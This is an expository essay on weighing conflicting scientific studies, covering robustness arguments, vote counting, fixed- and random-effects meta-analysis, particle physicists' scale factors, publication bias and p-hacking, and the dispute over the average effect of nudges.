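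Something similar happens in the shared-flaw example if the flaw produces a positive result every time instead of 80% of the time. Thirty positive results out of thirty would then raise the odds by only about 1%, because thirty sound studies with 80% power would almost never all be positive.

Claveau and Grenier found that sources sharing none of their reasons for being unreliable always gave stronger support than sources sharing all of them. When sources were only partly independent, there were exceptions. They concluded that the variety of evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, add that the value of agreement depends on how one models unreliability. So a reader should ask how the studies could have gone wrong rather than just count the methods.

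### From pollen to influenza

Scientists often call a result *robust* if they can detect it in several different ways. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* describes a quick argument for robustness that William Wimsatt gave in 1981. If each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that they all mislead is *pⁿ*. For three methods that each mislead 10% of the time, that is one in a thousand. But this relies on the same assumption of independence that produced the ratio of 4,096.

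Schupbach argues that scientists' methods often aren't independent in this way, even when scientists are right to treat them as diverse. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water moved about. He first thought this was peculiar to the plant he was studying, but the pollen of other plants moved too. Then he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved, so the cause couldn't be some force found only in living things.

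Brown's experiments had a lot in common, including the water and the way he suspended the particles, so one mistake could have affected them all. He still learned something from each new material because it ruled out a possible explanation. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, and in 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the movement of molecules. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds diversity when it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival explanation that the earlier tests left open. In the shared-flaw example, the flaw is the rival explanation, so a test adds diversity if its method doesn't have that flaw.

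Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, is more sceptical. He points out that different methods can agree on something false, and cites a study by Rasmussen in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopes showed the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane in bacteria that scientists now consider an artefact. But Culp used the same episode to defend robustness, because biologists recognised the error when they found that mesosomes appeared only with some preparation methods.

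Stegenga's main complaint is that different methods usually give conflicting results, which scientists have no systematic way to combine. His example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe it spreads only by close contact, because outbreaks rarely disperse over long distances and medical staff seldom catch it without providing close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could spread through the air, citing mathematical models, experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and a case in which one passenger infected many others on an aeroplane that sat on the ground for hours. Stegenga says that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases.

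That seems too strong. Likelihood ratios give a common scale for these different kinds of evidence, though people have to estimate them by judgment. Asking how probable each result would be under each hypothesis also shows that some of the disagreement isn't real. The clinicians' evidence counts mainly against transmission over long distances, and much less against transmission during several hours in a closed cabin. *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga, defends robustness as a goal for scientists even when their evidence disagrees. But Stegenga is right that the advice to collect more kinds of evidence doesn't tell anyone what to believe in the meantime.

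### A thousand studies of peanut butter

The requirement of total evidence covers all *relevant* evidence, and people can disagree about what is relevant. Effingham and Price (2017), in *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat*, imagine a study with a 1% false-positive rate that finds a significant link between eating peanut butter and lower cholesterol. A reader then learns that the same company ran 999 other studies of peanut butter, each looking at a different outcome, such as fertility or resistance to dengue fever. About ten of the thousand would be significant by chance alone. The question is whether learning of the other studies should lower the reader's confidence in the cholesterol result.

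The philosopher Matthew Kotzen argues that the results of other tests need not change how strongly one result supports a conclusion. He imagines a vat of dice in which 1% always roll a six and the rest are fair. If a die drawn at random from the vat rolls three sixes in a row, there is a 69% chance that it is biased. Rolling another 99,999 dice from the vat doesn't change that chance, whatever numbers come up.

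Effingham and Price accept that the mere existence of other studies makes no difference, but argue that the results of those studies do. In Kotzen's example, we already know that 1% of the dice are biased, but nobody knows in advance what proportion of a company's hypotheses are true. If 100,000 dice produce only about 463 runs of three sixes, as fair dice would, any die that rolled three sixes is probably fair. If half of the dice produce such a run, any die that did is almost certainly biased.

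In the peanut butter case, suppose for simplicity that studies always detect a real link. If 10 of the 1,000 studies are significant, chance can account for all of them. If 20 are significant, about half of those links are probably real. If 200 are significant, about 96% are probably real, even though the cholesterol study itself is the same in each case.

Kotzen also objects that independent studies provide no evidence about each other. If they did, Kotzen argues, there would be no way to say which ones count, and a reader might have to consider studies of heart surgery and memory loss. Effingham and Price reply that the studies are evidence of how often hypotheses of this kind are true, just as other people's HIV tests are evidence of how common HIV is. They suggest using studies on similar subjects, but admit that they have no exact rule for choosing them.

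Effingham and Price have the better argument, because a reader who doesn't know how often such hypotheses are true can learn it from the other results. In practice the effect is often small, as they acknowledge, because direct evidence about peanut butter and cholesterol would usually outweigh it. Still, the rebuttal requirement can't account for the effect, because a null result on dengue fever doesn't contradict the finding about cholesterol and so doesn't call for a rebuttal.

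### Do we know more after two studies disagree?

In 2019 the psychologists Koehler and Pennycook published six experiments on how people react to conflicting studies. Participants read about two studies of the same question, such as whether a new mathematics curriculum raises test scores. The first study always found an effect, while the second found a similar effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on the group. Participants then said whether we now know more, the same or less.

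People consistently thought they had learned less when the studies conflicted. The fourth experiment asked 885 Americans whether they knew less (1), the same (2) or more (3) than before either study. The average answer was 2.66 when the results agreed, 2.42 when the second study found nothing and 2.38 when it found the opposite. In other experiments, telling people that an independent reviewer had found both studies well executed didn't help, nor did doubling the size of the follow-up study.

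The last experiment compared 501 members of the public with 294 scientists from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The scientists were more likely to say that we know more, but they also gave lower ratings when the results conflicted, mostly moving from "more" to "the same", with relatively few choosing "less". Members of the public were much more likely than the scientists to agree that if a hypothesis is correct, every study that tests it will support it.

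Whether these answers are mistakes depends on what "know more" means. With the numbers used earlier, a reader who starts undecided is 94% confident after one positive result and 77% confident after a null result follows it. The reader is then less certain than after the first study, but better informed, and still more confident than before either study. Good's argument is that people can expect to make better decisions by using each new result, though it may leave them less certain. So it's understandable that people said "less" when asked only about the follow-up study, but that answer is harder to defend when the comparison is with having no studies at all.

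### Where do the numbers come from?

The obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the right numbers. People start with different odds, and a published paper rarely gives the probability that its method is flawed.

Disagreement about the starting odds is easier to handle, because a reviewer can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own odds. Disagreement about the likelihoods is harder, but the reviewer can try several values and see which assumptions change the ratio most. If the four independent studies had 50% power instead of 80%, the ratio for three positives and a null would fall from 862 to 526, which would hardly change anyone's mind. If they had 80% power but a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5%, perhaps because the researchers tried several analyses, the ratio would fall to 16.

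The chance of a shared flaw matters even more, and it is usually the number people know least about. Three positive studies have a combined likelihood ratio of about 98 if that chance is 1%, but only 5 if it is 20%. Readers who decline to estimate the chance and multiply the ratios as if the studies were independent are assuming it is zero. It is better to give a range and admit that the conclusion depends on it. The moderate form of the rebuttal requirement depends on similar judgments but doesn't require anyone to state them as numbers.

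*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* raises a different problem. Statisticians often don't use all their data because it would be too unwieldy, and the paper takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the ideal of using all the evidence. But Good's argument is about evidence that takes no time, effort or money to use, and reading another hundred studies takes time. A reader can reasonably stop before reading them all, as long as they choose what to skip without knowing which side it would favour.

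## Counting and pooling studies

Most reviewers either count the studies on each side or average their estimates, and few use likelihood ratios. Counting and averaging both include all the evidence, whether or not contrary results have been rebutted, but they can give opposite answers from the same studies.

### The side with more studies wins

Elliott-Graves (2025), in *Re-evaluating Heterogeneity in Evidence Synthesis*, describes *vote counting* as sorting studies into three groups: significant results for a hypothesis, significant results against it, and non-significant results. The largest group wins. By this rule, "no significant effect" narrowly wins in Neumark and Shirley's count of minimum wage estimates, by 50% to 46.2%.

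*Why vote-counting is bad* uses a hypothetical example to show how misleading it can be to give each study an equal vote. Two small studies, with 50 participants between them, find large effects, and a third, with 550 participants, finds almost none. The vote is two to one in favor of an effect, although more than 90% of the participants were in the third study.

In 1980 the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that the problems with counting significant results can get worse as studies accumulate. A study of a real effect very rarely gives a significant result in the wrong direction, so nearly all results are either significant in the right direction or non-significant. The more studies there are, the closer the share of significant results comes to the studies' power. If the power is below 50%, non-significant results will almost certainly be the majority once there are enough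 studies.

Suppose each study has 30% power. With five studies, the count favors the effect only if at least three are significant, which has a probability of 16%. The table compares this with the probability that the average of the same studies is significant.

| Number of studies | Chance that a vote count finds the effect | Chance that the average is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 89% |
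| 11 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 21 | 3% | Over 99.99% |

The company with the harmful product shows how much information is lost by counting studies. Its 40 studies had 20% power, and 32 of them found no significant harm. Even if it had published all 40, a vote count would favor the product by 32 to 8. But the average of the 40 estimates would typically be about seven standard errors from zero. The average of the 32 published estimates would typically still be more than four standard errors from zero, because most of them point towards harm without being significant. The company's selective publication therefore misleads people who count verdicts, but mostly doesn't mislead those who can get the estimates and average them.

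Counting is defensible when the studies report too little data to calculate an effect size. Otherwise it has few defenders, but people still do it without noticing. *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn’t)*, a blog post about reviews in ecology, gives the phrase "most studies suggest" as an example.

### Four studies against one

Suppose four studies estimate an effect at 0.30 and a fifth estimates it at −0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. A vote count would record four significant results and one non-significant one, which clearly favours an effect. But it would have counted the fifth study the same way if the estimate had been +0.19.

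The usual way to average studies is *inverse-variance pooling*, which weights each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. These five studies are equally precise, so they get equal weight, and their pooled mean is 0.22.

The uncertainty of that mean depends on why the studies differ. A *fixed-effect* model usually assumes that the studies all estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. The standard error of the mean is then 0.10/√5, or 0.045, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.31. On this assumption, the contrary result is due to chance. It lowers the mean from 0.30 to 0.22 but doesn't make the mean less certain.

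A statistic called *Q* tests whether chance could plausibly explain the differences between the studies' results. For each study, the reviewer divides the gap between its estimate and the pooled mean by the study's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. The four agreeing studies contribute 0.64 each and the contrary study contributes 10.24, which makes 12.8. If chance were the only cause of the differences, Q would average 4, the number of studies minus one (its *degrees of freedom*), and would reach 12.8 only about 1.2% of the time. The true effects therefore probably vary between the studies, which statisticians call *heterogeneity*, or at least one study is biased.

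Another measure, *I²*, estimates the percentage of variation in the studies' results that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. Here it is (12.8 − 4)/12.8, or 69%. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) say in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, that values from 50% to 90% may represent substantial heterogeneity, but they warn against relying on such thresholds. What counts as high also depends on the field. According to Elliott-Graves, ecologists should expect about 90%, while in medicine 30% to 55% of meta-analyses have an *I²* of zero.

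I² is easy to misread because it depends on the precision of the studies as well as on how much they disagree. The same five estimates would give an I² of 92% if their standard errors were 0.05, but zero if their standard errors were 0.20, and the contrary result would then look like chance variation. A low I² in a set of small studies is therefore weak evidence that they agree. *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* recommends using the standard deviation of the effects and the prediction interval instead, because they show directly how much the effects vary.

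### If the true effects differ

A *random-effects* model assumes that each study has its own true effect, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The simplest way to estimate the variance of that distribution compares Q with its degrees of freedom. For five equally precise studies, with weights of 100 each, it is:

(12.8 − 4) / (500 − 100) = 0.022

The square root of 0.022 is about 0.15, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 around their mean of 0.22. If this estimate is right, about 7% of the true effects are below zero.

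The model adds this variance to each study's own variance of 0.010, for a total of 0.032. The standard error of the mean is then √(0.032/5), or 0.08, and the confidence interval widens to between 0.06 and 0.38. Five studies that disagree this much estimate the average only about as precisely as one and a half studies would without heterogeneity. Under aggregate weighing, a finding can stand even if a contrary result has not been rebutted, but the disagreement makes the estimate less precise.

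Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the 0.022, which is estimated from only five studies. Deeks and colleagues describe an adjustment for this, and Cochrane's software prompts reviewers to use it in cases like this one. The adjusted interval runs from −0.002 to 0.442, which just includes zero. The contrary study would then make the average effect lose statistical significance, even though the other four studies agree perfectly.

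The model also estimates the true effect in each study as a weighted average of the study's own result and the overall mean. For the contrary study, the weights are 69% on its result of −0.10 and 31% on the mean of 0.22, so the estimate is about zero. Someone who accepts the model should therefore doubt that the contrary study found a real harm, but should also doubt that there was any benefit in that study.

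Readers often want to know what to expect next time, and the confidence interval doesn't answer that, because it concerns only the average effect. A *prediction interval* gives a range for the true effect in a new, similar study. It combines the variance between studies with the uncertainty of the mean, and uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 because there are so few studies. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, and the 95% prediction interval is:

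0.22 ± 3.18 × √(0.022 + 0.0064), or about −0.32 to 0.76

Deeks and colleagues use four degrees of freedom, which gives a prediction interval of −0.25 to 0.69. Either way, a new study could plausibly have a true effect well below zero, and a result like the contrary study's would not be surprising. If 100 studies had the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.22 ± 0.035, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.08 to 0.52. More studies would make the estimate of the average effect more precise, but the effect would still vary just as much from place to place.

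These calculations assume a bell-shaped distribution, and five studies are too few to check that assumption. Four identical results and one far below them look at least as much like two different situations as like five draws from one distribution. Deeks and colleagues point out that if the studies differ because some are biased, the average will be correct only if the biases cancel out, which they consider unlikely.

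Defenders of the fixed-effect model say that it needs fewer assumptions and that its result still describes the typical effect in the included studies. It is reasonable to use the model for that purpose, but much less reasonable to quote its narrow interval of 0.13 to 0.31 to someone who wants to apply the finding elsewhere.

### How physicists widen the error

Particle physicists have another way to deal with conflicting measurements. A particle's mass is the same everywhere, so if measurements of it differ by more than chance allows, at least one of them is wrong. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the field's standard reference work, explains that at least one experiment's stated error is probably too small. Since the group often can't tell which one, it assumes that all the stated errors are too small by the same factor. This *scale factor* is the square root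 of the ratio of Q to its degrees of freedom.

In the five-study example, the factor is √(12.8/4), or 1.79. Multiplying the fixed-effect standard error of 0.045 by 1.79 gives 0.08, the same standard error as in the random-effects model. The larger error is meant to warn readers that the experiments don't yet allow a precise answer. When two equally precise measurements are far apart, the procedure produces an error of about half the gap between them, so the quoted range roughly covers both. If Q is very large, the group may decline to use an average. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) calculates a factor of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity.

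The two methods agree here only because the five studies are equally precise. Suppose the contrary study had a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.10. It would get half the weight in the ordinary weighted average, which would fall to 0.10. The scale factor never changes the average, so that method would give 0.10 ± 0.10. The random-effects model would give 0.21 ± 0.11, because the contrary study would get only 22% of the weight, uncomfortably close to the 20% it would get if each study had one vote.

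The better answer depends on why the results disagree. If the true effects vary from place to place, a very precise study still covers only one place, and it should not dominate the average, so the random-effects model is appropriate. If there is one true value, a precise study should usually count for more, unless its precision is exaggerated. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) objects that the group's rules keep the average unchanged "by fiat", and proposes a model closer to those used in meta-analysis. *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results* (2023), which uses the W boson's mass as an example, also recommends random-effects models to physicists.

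Simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021) give them some support. The random-effects model still gave reliable intervals when the data came from a model like the scale factor's, but a scale-factor analysis could be unreliable when the true values varied. However, Pustejovsky (2026), in *Statistical methodology for social science meta-analysis*, complains that the search for robust methods has drawn statisticians away from building models they would believe. He wants more models that describe how the results came about.

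### Leaving out the odd one

Faced with a wide interval, a reviewer may be tempted to drop the contrary study. In the original example, with equal standard errors, this would change almost everything:

| Random-effects result | All five studies | Without the contrary study |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
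| I² | 69% | 0% |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.32 to 0.76 | 0.08 to 0.52 |

The conflict disappears from the last column only because the reviewer has removed the study that disagreed.

Dropping studies because of their results also biases the average. Suppose five sound studies, each with a standard error of 0.10, test a treatment that does nothing, and a reviewer always drops the least favourable one. The other four will average about 0.03 above zero, which is more than half the standard error of that average. This bias can arise without fraud, even when the reviewer sincerely believes the dropped study was bad.

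Deeks and colleagues generally advise against excluding studies because of their results, since reviewers can nearly always find some difference to justify an exclusion. They suggest reporting the analysis both with and without an outlying study. Reviewers can check a proposed exclusion by asking whether the same flaw would have justified it if the study had found 0.30. The loose cable in the OPERA experiment passes this test because it would have spoiled the timing whatever the neutrinos' apparent speed.

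Most of the Particle Data Group's grounds for exclusion pass this test too, such as leaving out measurements that give no error or that later results have replaced. But the group also excludes measurements that are clearly inconsistent with others that seem more reliable, and it admits that its criterion for "more reliable" is sometimes quite subjective. Leaving CDF out of the average for the W boson's mass is the same kind of judgment. It can be right if there are separate grounds for trusting the other experiments more, but disagreement with the majority shouldn't be the only ground. The group itself warns that it is "not infrequent" for the odd result to be correct and the main body of data wrong. No averaging procedure can deal well with both that possibility and the possibility that the odd result is wrong.

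### Why does one study differ?

Pooling can't explain why the contrary study came out differently. To look for a reason, reviewers use *moderator analysis*, which tests whether the effect changes with some feature of the studies, such as the dose or the age of the participants. The simplest way is to divide the studies into two groups by that feature, pool each group separately, and compare the two averages.

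Pooling studies with conflicting results can lead to a discovery. Ecologists had long disagreed about the *enemy release hypothesis*, which holds that plants thrive in a new country because they have escaped the animals that ate them at home. Elliott-Graves describes a 2006 meta-analysis in which Parker and colleagues pooled 63 field experiments. Native plant-eaters reduced the abundance of introduced plants by 28%, while introduced plant-eaters increased it by 65%. Both results seemed to count against the hypothesis. But native vertebrates reduced the introduced plants' survival three to five times as much as native invertebrates did.

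Elliott-Graves's explanation is that the native invertebrates were mostly specialists that kept to the native plants they were used to, while introduced vertebrates ate almost anything. Introduced plants therefore escape their enemies only where the local plant-eaters are specialists and nobody has brought in generalists. The reviewers would have missed this if they had dropped the studies of either group to make the results more consistent.

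According to Elliott-Graves, Parker and colleagues found the pattern while examining results they had already seen. Deeks and colleagues would treat an explanation found that way as a hypothesis, and they want reviewers, before looking at the results, to name the features they will test. Their standard seems a little strict for a pattern that makes biological sense and draws on 63 experiments, but it is about right for smaller reviews.

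With five studies, moderator analysis is close to useless. Any feature that sets the contrary study apart from the other four will appear to explain the disagreement completely. The gap between the two groups is 0.40, or 3.6 times its standard error, and no variation is left within either group. Suppose a reviewer records ten yes-or-no features of each study, all unrelated to the effect and each as likely to be present as absent. The chance that at least one of them will single out the contrary study is 48%. With twenty features, the chance is 72%. Deeks and colleagues say that reviewers should generally not attempt *meta-regression*, a more flexible version of the same analysis, with fewer than ten studies.

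A new study is a much better test. Suppose only the contrary study had older participants, and someone suspects that age explains its result. A sixth study could recruit older people and otherwise copy the four that agreed. Its result should be near −0.10 if age explains the difference, and near 0.30 if age is irrelevant and the other four are right. With a standard error of 0.10, a cut-off halfway between these values would lead to the wrong explanation only about 2% of the time.

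## When agreement across studies misleads

Pooling studies gives a fair answer only if the studies a reviewer can find are representative of those researchers ran. Otherwise, the published results may agree mainly because conflicting results were never published.

Suppose 200 teams test a treatment that does nothing, each with a standard error of 0.10, and journals publish only significantly favourable results. About five teams will get such a result by chance. Their estimates will average about 0.23, more than five standard errors of that average from zero. The five will also agree unusually well. Five studies of a single effect, published regardless of their results, would have a Q of about 4, but these will have a Q of about 0.5 because nearly all their estimates fall just above the significance threshold of 0.196. A reader who takes close agreement as a sign of quality would therefore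 trust the selected studies more than the unselected ones.

### Ten studies with a small bias in each

Researchers can produce the same kind of agreement before submitting anything to a journal. They can leave out whole studies (*file-drawering*) or report whichever analysis came out best (*p-hacking*). In *99% Impossible*, Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues stress that neither requires dishonesty. A team that measures two outcomes and finds support in only one may sincerely conclude that this measure was more sensitive, and report only that one.

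Vosgerau and colleagues studied how p-hacking affects an *internal meta-analysis*, which pools the studies within a single paper. They calculated that p-hacking mild enough to give one study a false-positive rate of 8% gives a ten-study internal meta-analysis a rate of 83%.

A simplified version shows why the figure is so high. Suppose the true effect is zero, and in each study a researcher runs three independent analyses and reports the most favourable. One analysis has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, and the best of three has a 7.3% chance. The reported estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, which seldom matters in one study. Pooling ten studies divides the standard error by √10, or about 3.2, but leaves the bias as it was. The pooled estimate is then about 2.7 of its own standard errors above zero on average, and it passes 1.96 about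 83% of the time. With 30 studies it would almost always pass. (Real analyses of the same data overlap, so a researcher would have to try more than three to get this much bias.)

A reviewer of Vosgerau and colleagues' paper suggested that researchers might p-hack only to reach significance, and return to their original analysis if that failed. The bias in the pooled result could then be smaller. Vosgerau and colleagues find this unrealistic, because the person who pools the studies is the same person who preferred the better-looking analysis.

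File-drawering has a similar effect. If a team runs eight studies of a non-existent effect, without any p-hacking, and reports only the best five, the false-positive rate of the pooled result rises from 5% to 19%. Reporting more studies can make matters worse if the team chooses which ones to add. Vosgerau and colleagues imagine a paper that reports one barely significant study and omits two equally weak results in opposite directions. Adding both would make the pooled result non-significant, but adding only the favourable one would make it look stronger.

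Their real example is a 2015 paper in which only two of 18 studies were significant. The pooled result of all 18 was 3.81 standard errors from zero. The editor who accepted the paper called it a template for what top journals should publish. If the studies were about equally precise, the average one was 0.9 standard errors above zero. Either a small true effect or about as much bias as in the three-analysis example would produce that average. The pooled result can't rule out p-hacking, though it isn't evidence that the researchers did it.

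Vosgerau and colleagues would accept an internal meta-analysis only if the researchers had recorded the analysis plan for every study in advance (*preregistration*), followed those plans, and decided which studies to include before running any of them. Few papers meet this standard, but large replication projects that run one agreed study in many laboratories usually do.

### Fifteen meta-analyses against new data

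In 1997 Jacques LeLorier and colleagues gave medical researchers an early warning that pooled results might not hold up. They compared 19 meta-analyses with 12 later randomised trials of at least 1,000 patients each. Across 40 outcomes, the meta-analyses failed to predict the trial's result 35% of the time. However, in every mismatch one source showed a significant effect and the other did not, and such a difference often isn't a real conflict. The estimates themselves differed significantly for only five of the 40 outcomes.

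In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019) compared 15 psychology meta-analyses with large preregistered replications on the same topics. The meta-analytic effects were about three times as large on average, and the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 pairs. They also tried several statistical corrections for publication bias, but the corrected estimates were still considerably larger than the replication estimates, and they concluded that the corrections don't work well enough.

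Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, object that calling the corrections failures assumes without proof that bias caused the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. The published literature still had some value, because topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications (a correlation of 0.72).

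To find out how much publication bias could explain, Lewis and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which every significant favourable result was published only because it was significant. They discarded those results and pooled the rest. In the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations. But in 62% of them the remaining effect was still larger than in the replication, so they thought it somewhat implausible that publication bias could explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications.

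That argument assumes that nobody selected for larger estimates among non-significant results, but a researcher who reports the better of two analyses inflates those results too. In one simulation by Vosgerau and colleagues, 20 studies of a zero effect all stayed non-significant after this mild p-hacking, yet their pooled effect was 0.20, about as large as what remained in the worst case.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain some of the gap. One of the effects is that imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of another group makes people more willing to have a real one. The individual studies chose groups that suited the local setting. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims as the other group, although the sites were in nine countries where levels of prejudice probably differed. Two of them had also replicated an experiment on how people learn categories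 and found an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. They removed several small differences in method over four more attempts, and the effect rose to 0.71.

These are plausible examples, but small differences usually seem to matter less than this. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 meta-analyses from multi-laboratory projects that varied only minor features of the sample and setting, and found no significant heterogeneity in 48. That evidence isn't decisive either, because an effect that is absent everywhere can't vary in size. Selective reporting probably explains much of the threefold gap, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

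### How to correct for studies nobody can see

The most direct correction is a *selection model*, which estimates how much less likely some results were to be published. In outline it works like this:

1. Assume a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually a bell curve, and work out how many studies of the given precision should have been significant.
2. Compare this with the published results. If non-significant results are scarcer than expected, estimate how strongly publication favoured significant ones.
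3. Give the published non-significant results extra weight, to stand in for the missing ones.

In practice a computer does all three at once, by finding the values that make the published results most probable.

Suppose reviewers find 20 equally precise studies. Ten have significant results, which average 0.40, and ten have non-significant results, which average 0.10. The plain average is 0.25. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each non-significant study should count five times, which lowers the average to 0.15. In the worst case that Lewis and colleagues considered, only the non-significant studies count, and the average is 0.10.

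Other corrections use the studies' standard errors. A small study needs a large estimate to be statistically significant, so publication bias tends to make small studies report larger effects than big ones. The reviewer fits a line or curve relating the estimates to their standard errors, then uses it to estimate the effect that a study with no chance error would find.

This works badly if small studies have larger effects for legitimate reasons. Data Colada, a blog by three of the four people who wrote *99% Impossible*, calls it a "crazy assumption" that sample size and effect size are unrelated. Researchers who expect a big effect may sensibly recruit fewer people. Neumark and Shirley made a related complaint about corrections in the minimum wage literature.

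*Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* averages estimates from many models instead of choosing one correction for publication bias. The models differ in whether they include an average effect, heterogeneity and publication bias, and in how the bias operates. Those that predicted the data better get more weight. Suppose a model without publication bias estimates an effect of 0.40 and a model with it estimates 0.05. If the two start with equal weight and the data are 19 times as probable under the model with bias, that model gets 95% of the weight and the average is about 0.07.

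The method also gives a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio that compares the models with an average effect to those without one. Averaging keeps the reviewer from relying on one bad model, but it doesn't help if all the heavily weighted models share a false assumption, such as the bell curve.

### Do nudges work?

All these problems came up in a dispute about *nudges*, which change how people see a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. One example is enrolling people in a scheme by default and letting them opt out. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They concluded that nudging works across many kinds of behaviour.

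Some early criticism of a meta-analysis of nudge studies focused on its 12 papers by two researchers whose work critics already distrusted. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* that the other 200 or so papers mattered more. If many of them were noisy studies published because their results were statistically significant, he wrote, averaging them would produce a wildly biased estimate with or without the 12 papers.

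Two letters in the same journal then reanalysed the data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used robust Bayesian meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and found average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

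Mertens and colleagues had checked for bias themselves. Their average fell to 0.31 if they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 if they assumed severe bias. They defended the larger figures by arguing that their *funnel plot*, a chart of the estimates against their standard errors, only partly supported the assumption of severe bias. Maier and colleagues replied that the result of the original article's statistical test counts as severe by a published standard. Mertens and colleagues responded in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich* (2022).

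The critics seem right that 0.43 is far too high, but their claim of "no evidence" was stronger than their results supported. The Bayes factor for nudges overall was close to 1, so the data were about as probable with an average effect as without one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, and the data favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. But for nudges that only provide information, their main analysis favoured no average effect by 34 to 1. They also found that true effects varied in nearly every category, so some nudges might work well even where the average was zero. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they said that with hindsight they would have written "No Overall Evidence" in the title.

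Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. With an average of 0.04 and the standard deviation of 0.32 that Maier and colleagues later reported, a bell curve implies that about 45% of nudges have true effects in the wrong direction. Yet about 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a bell curve fits only if most of those failures went unpublished. It's also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published results can't show which explanation is right.

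This is a strong objection to treating the near-zero average as established. The post's alternative summary, the average among nudges with positive true effects, is less useful. That average is 0.26 in the robust Bayesian model and 0.44 in a selection model, but any bell curve centred near zero has a positive half, and the average of that half depends mostly on how wide the curve is. A government that doesn't know in advance which nudges will work can't choose only the ones with positive effects.

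Better evidence comes from sets of trials in which every result is available, published or not. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with the full records of two government-linked "nudge units", which covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. The academic nudges had increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which was still clearly above zero. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the difference mainly to selective publication and low power in the academic studies. The academic nudges may also have been stronger, so bias may not explain the whole sixfold gap. Still, the fuller record suggests that typical nudges have a small effect, so neither 0.43 nor "no evidence" is a good summary.

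In *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš (2025) later applied the same correction to 144 estimates from 91 studies, using robust Bayesian meta-analysis. They reached a similar conclusion to the nudge letter, which Bartoš had also worked on. This only weakly supports the letter, because both analyses use the same method and would share its errors.

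### The average of a large lunch and a vegetarian menu

Another objection is that an average nudge effect would mean nothing even if every study were published. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022) argued this in the Data Colada post *Meaningless Means #1* by looking up the largest and smallest effects in two of the categories that Mertens and colleagues used.

Among studies of food choices, the largest effect was 3.08, from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when staff served bigger portions. The lowest was −0.24, from an online experiment in which people chose fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. The researchers had expected that, so the result could as easily count as +0.24. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which isn't a useful forecast for any food nudge.

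Among reminders, the largest effect, 1.18, came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed on time. The original study found no significant effect in its full sample of 46, but it did find one among the 20 white participants. The meta-analysis included only that subgroup, which added a selection bias the original study didn't have, though Mertens and colleagues said they had asked for the other teenagers' results and received no reply.

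Data Colada invited all the researchers it discussed to respond. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, replied that she was surprised to find it in the meta-analysis, because it involved "no nudging". The customers had no choice of portion size.

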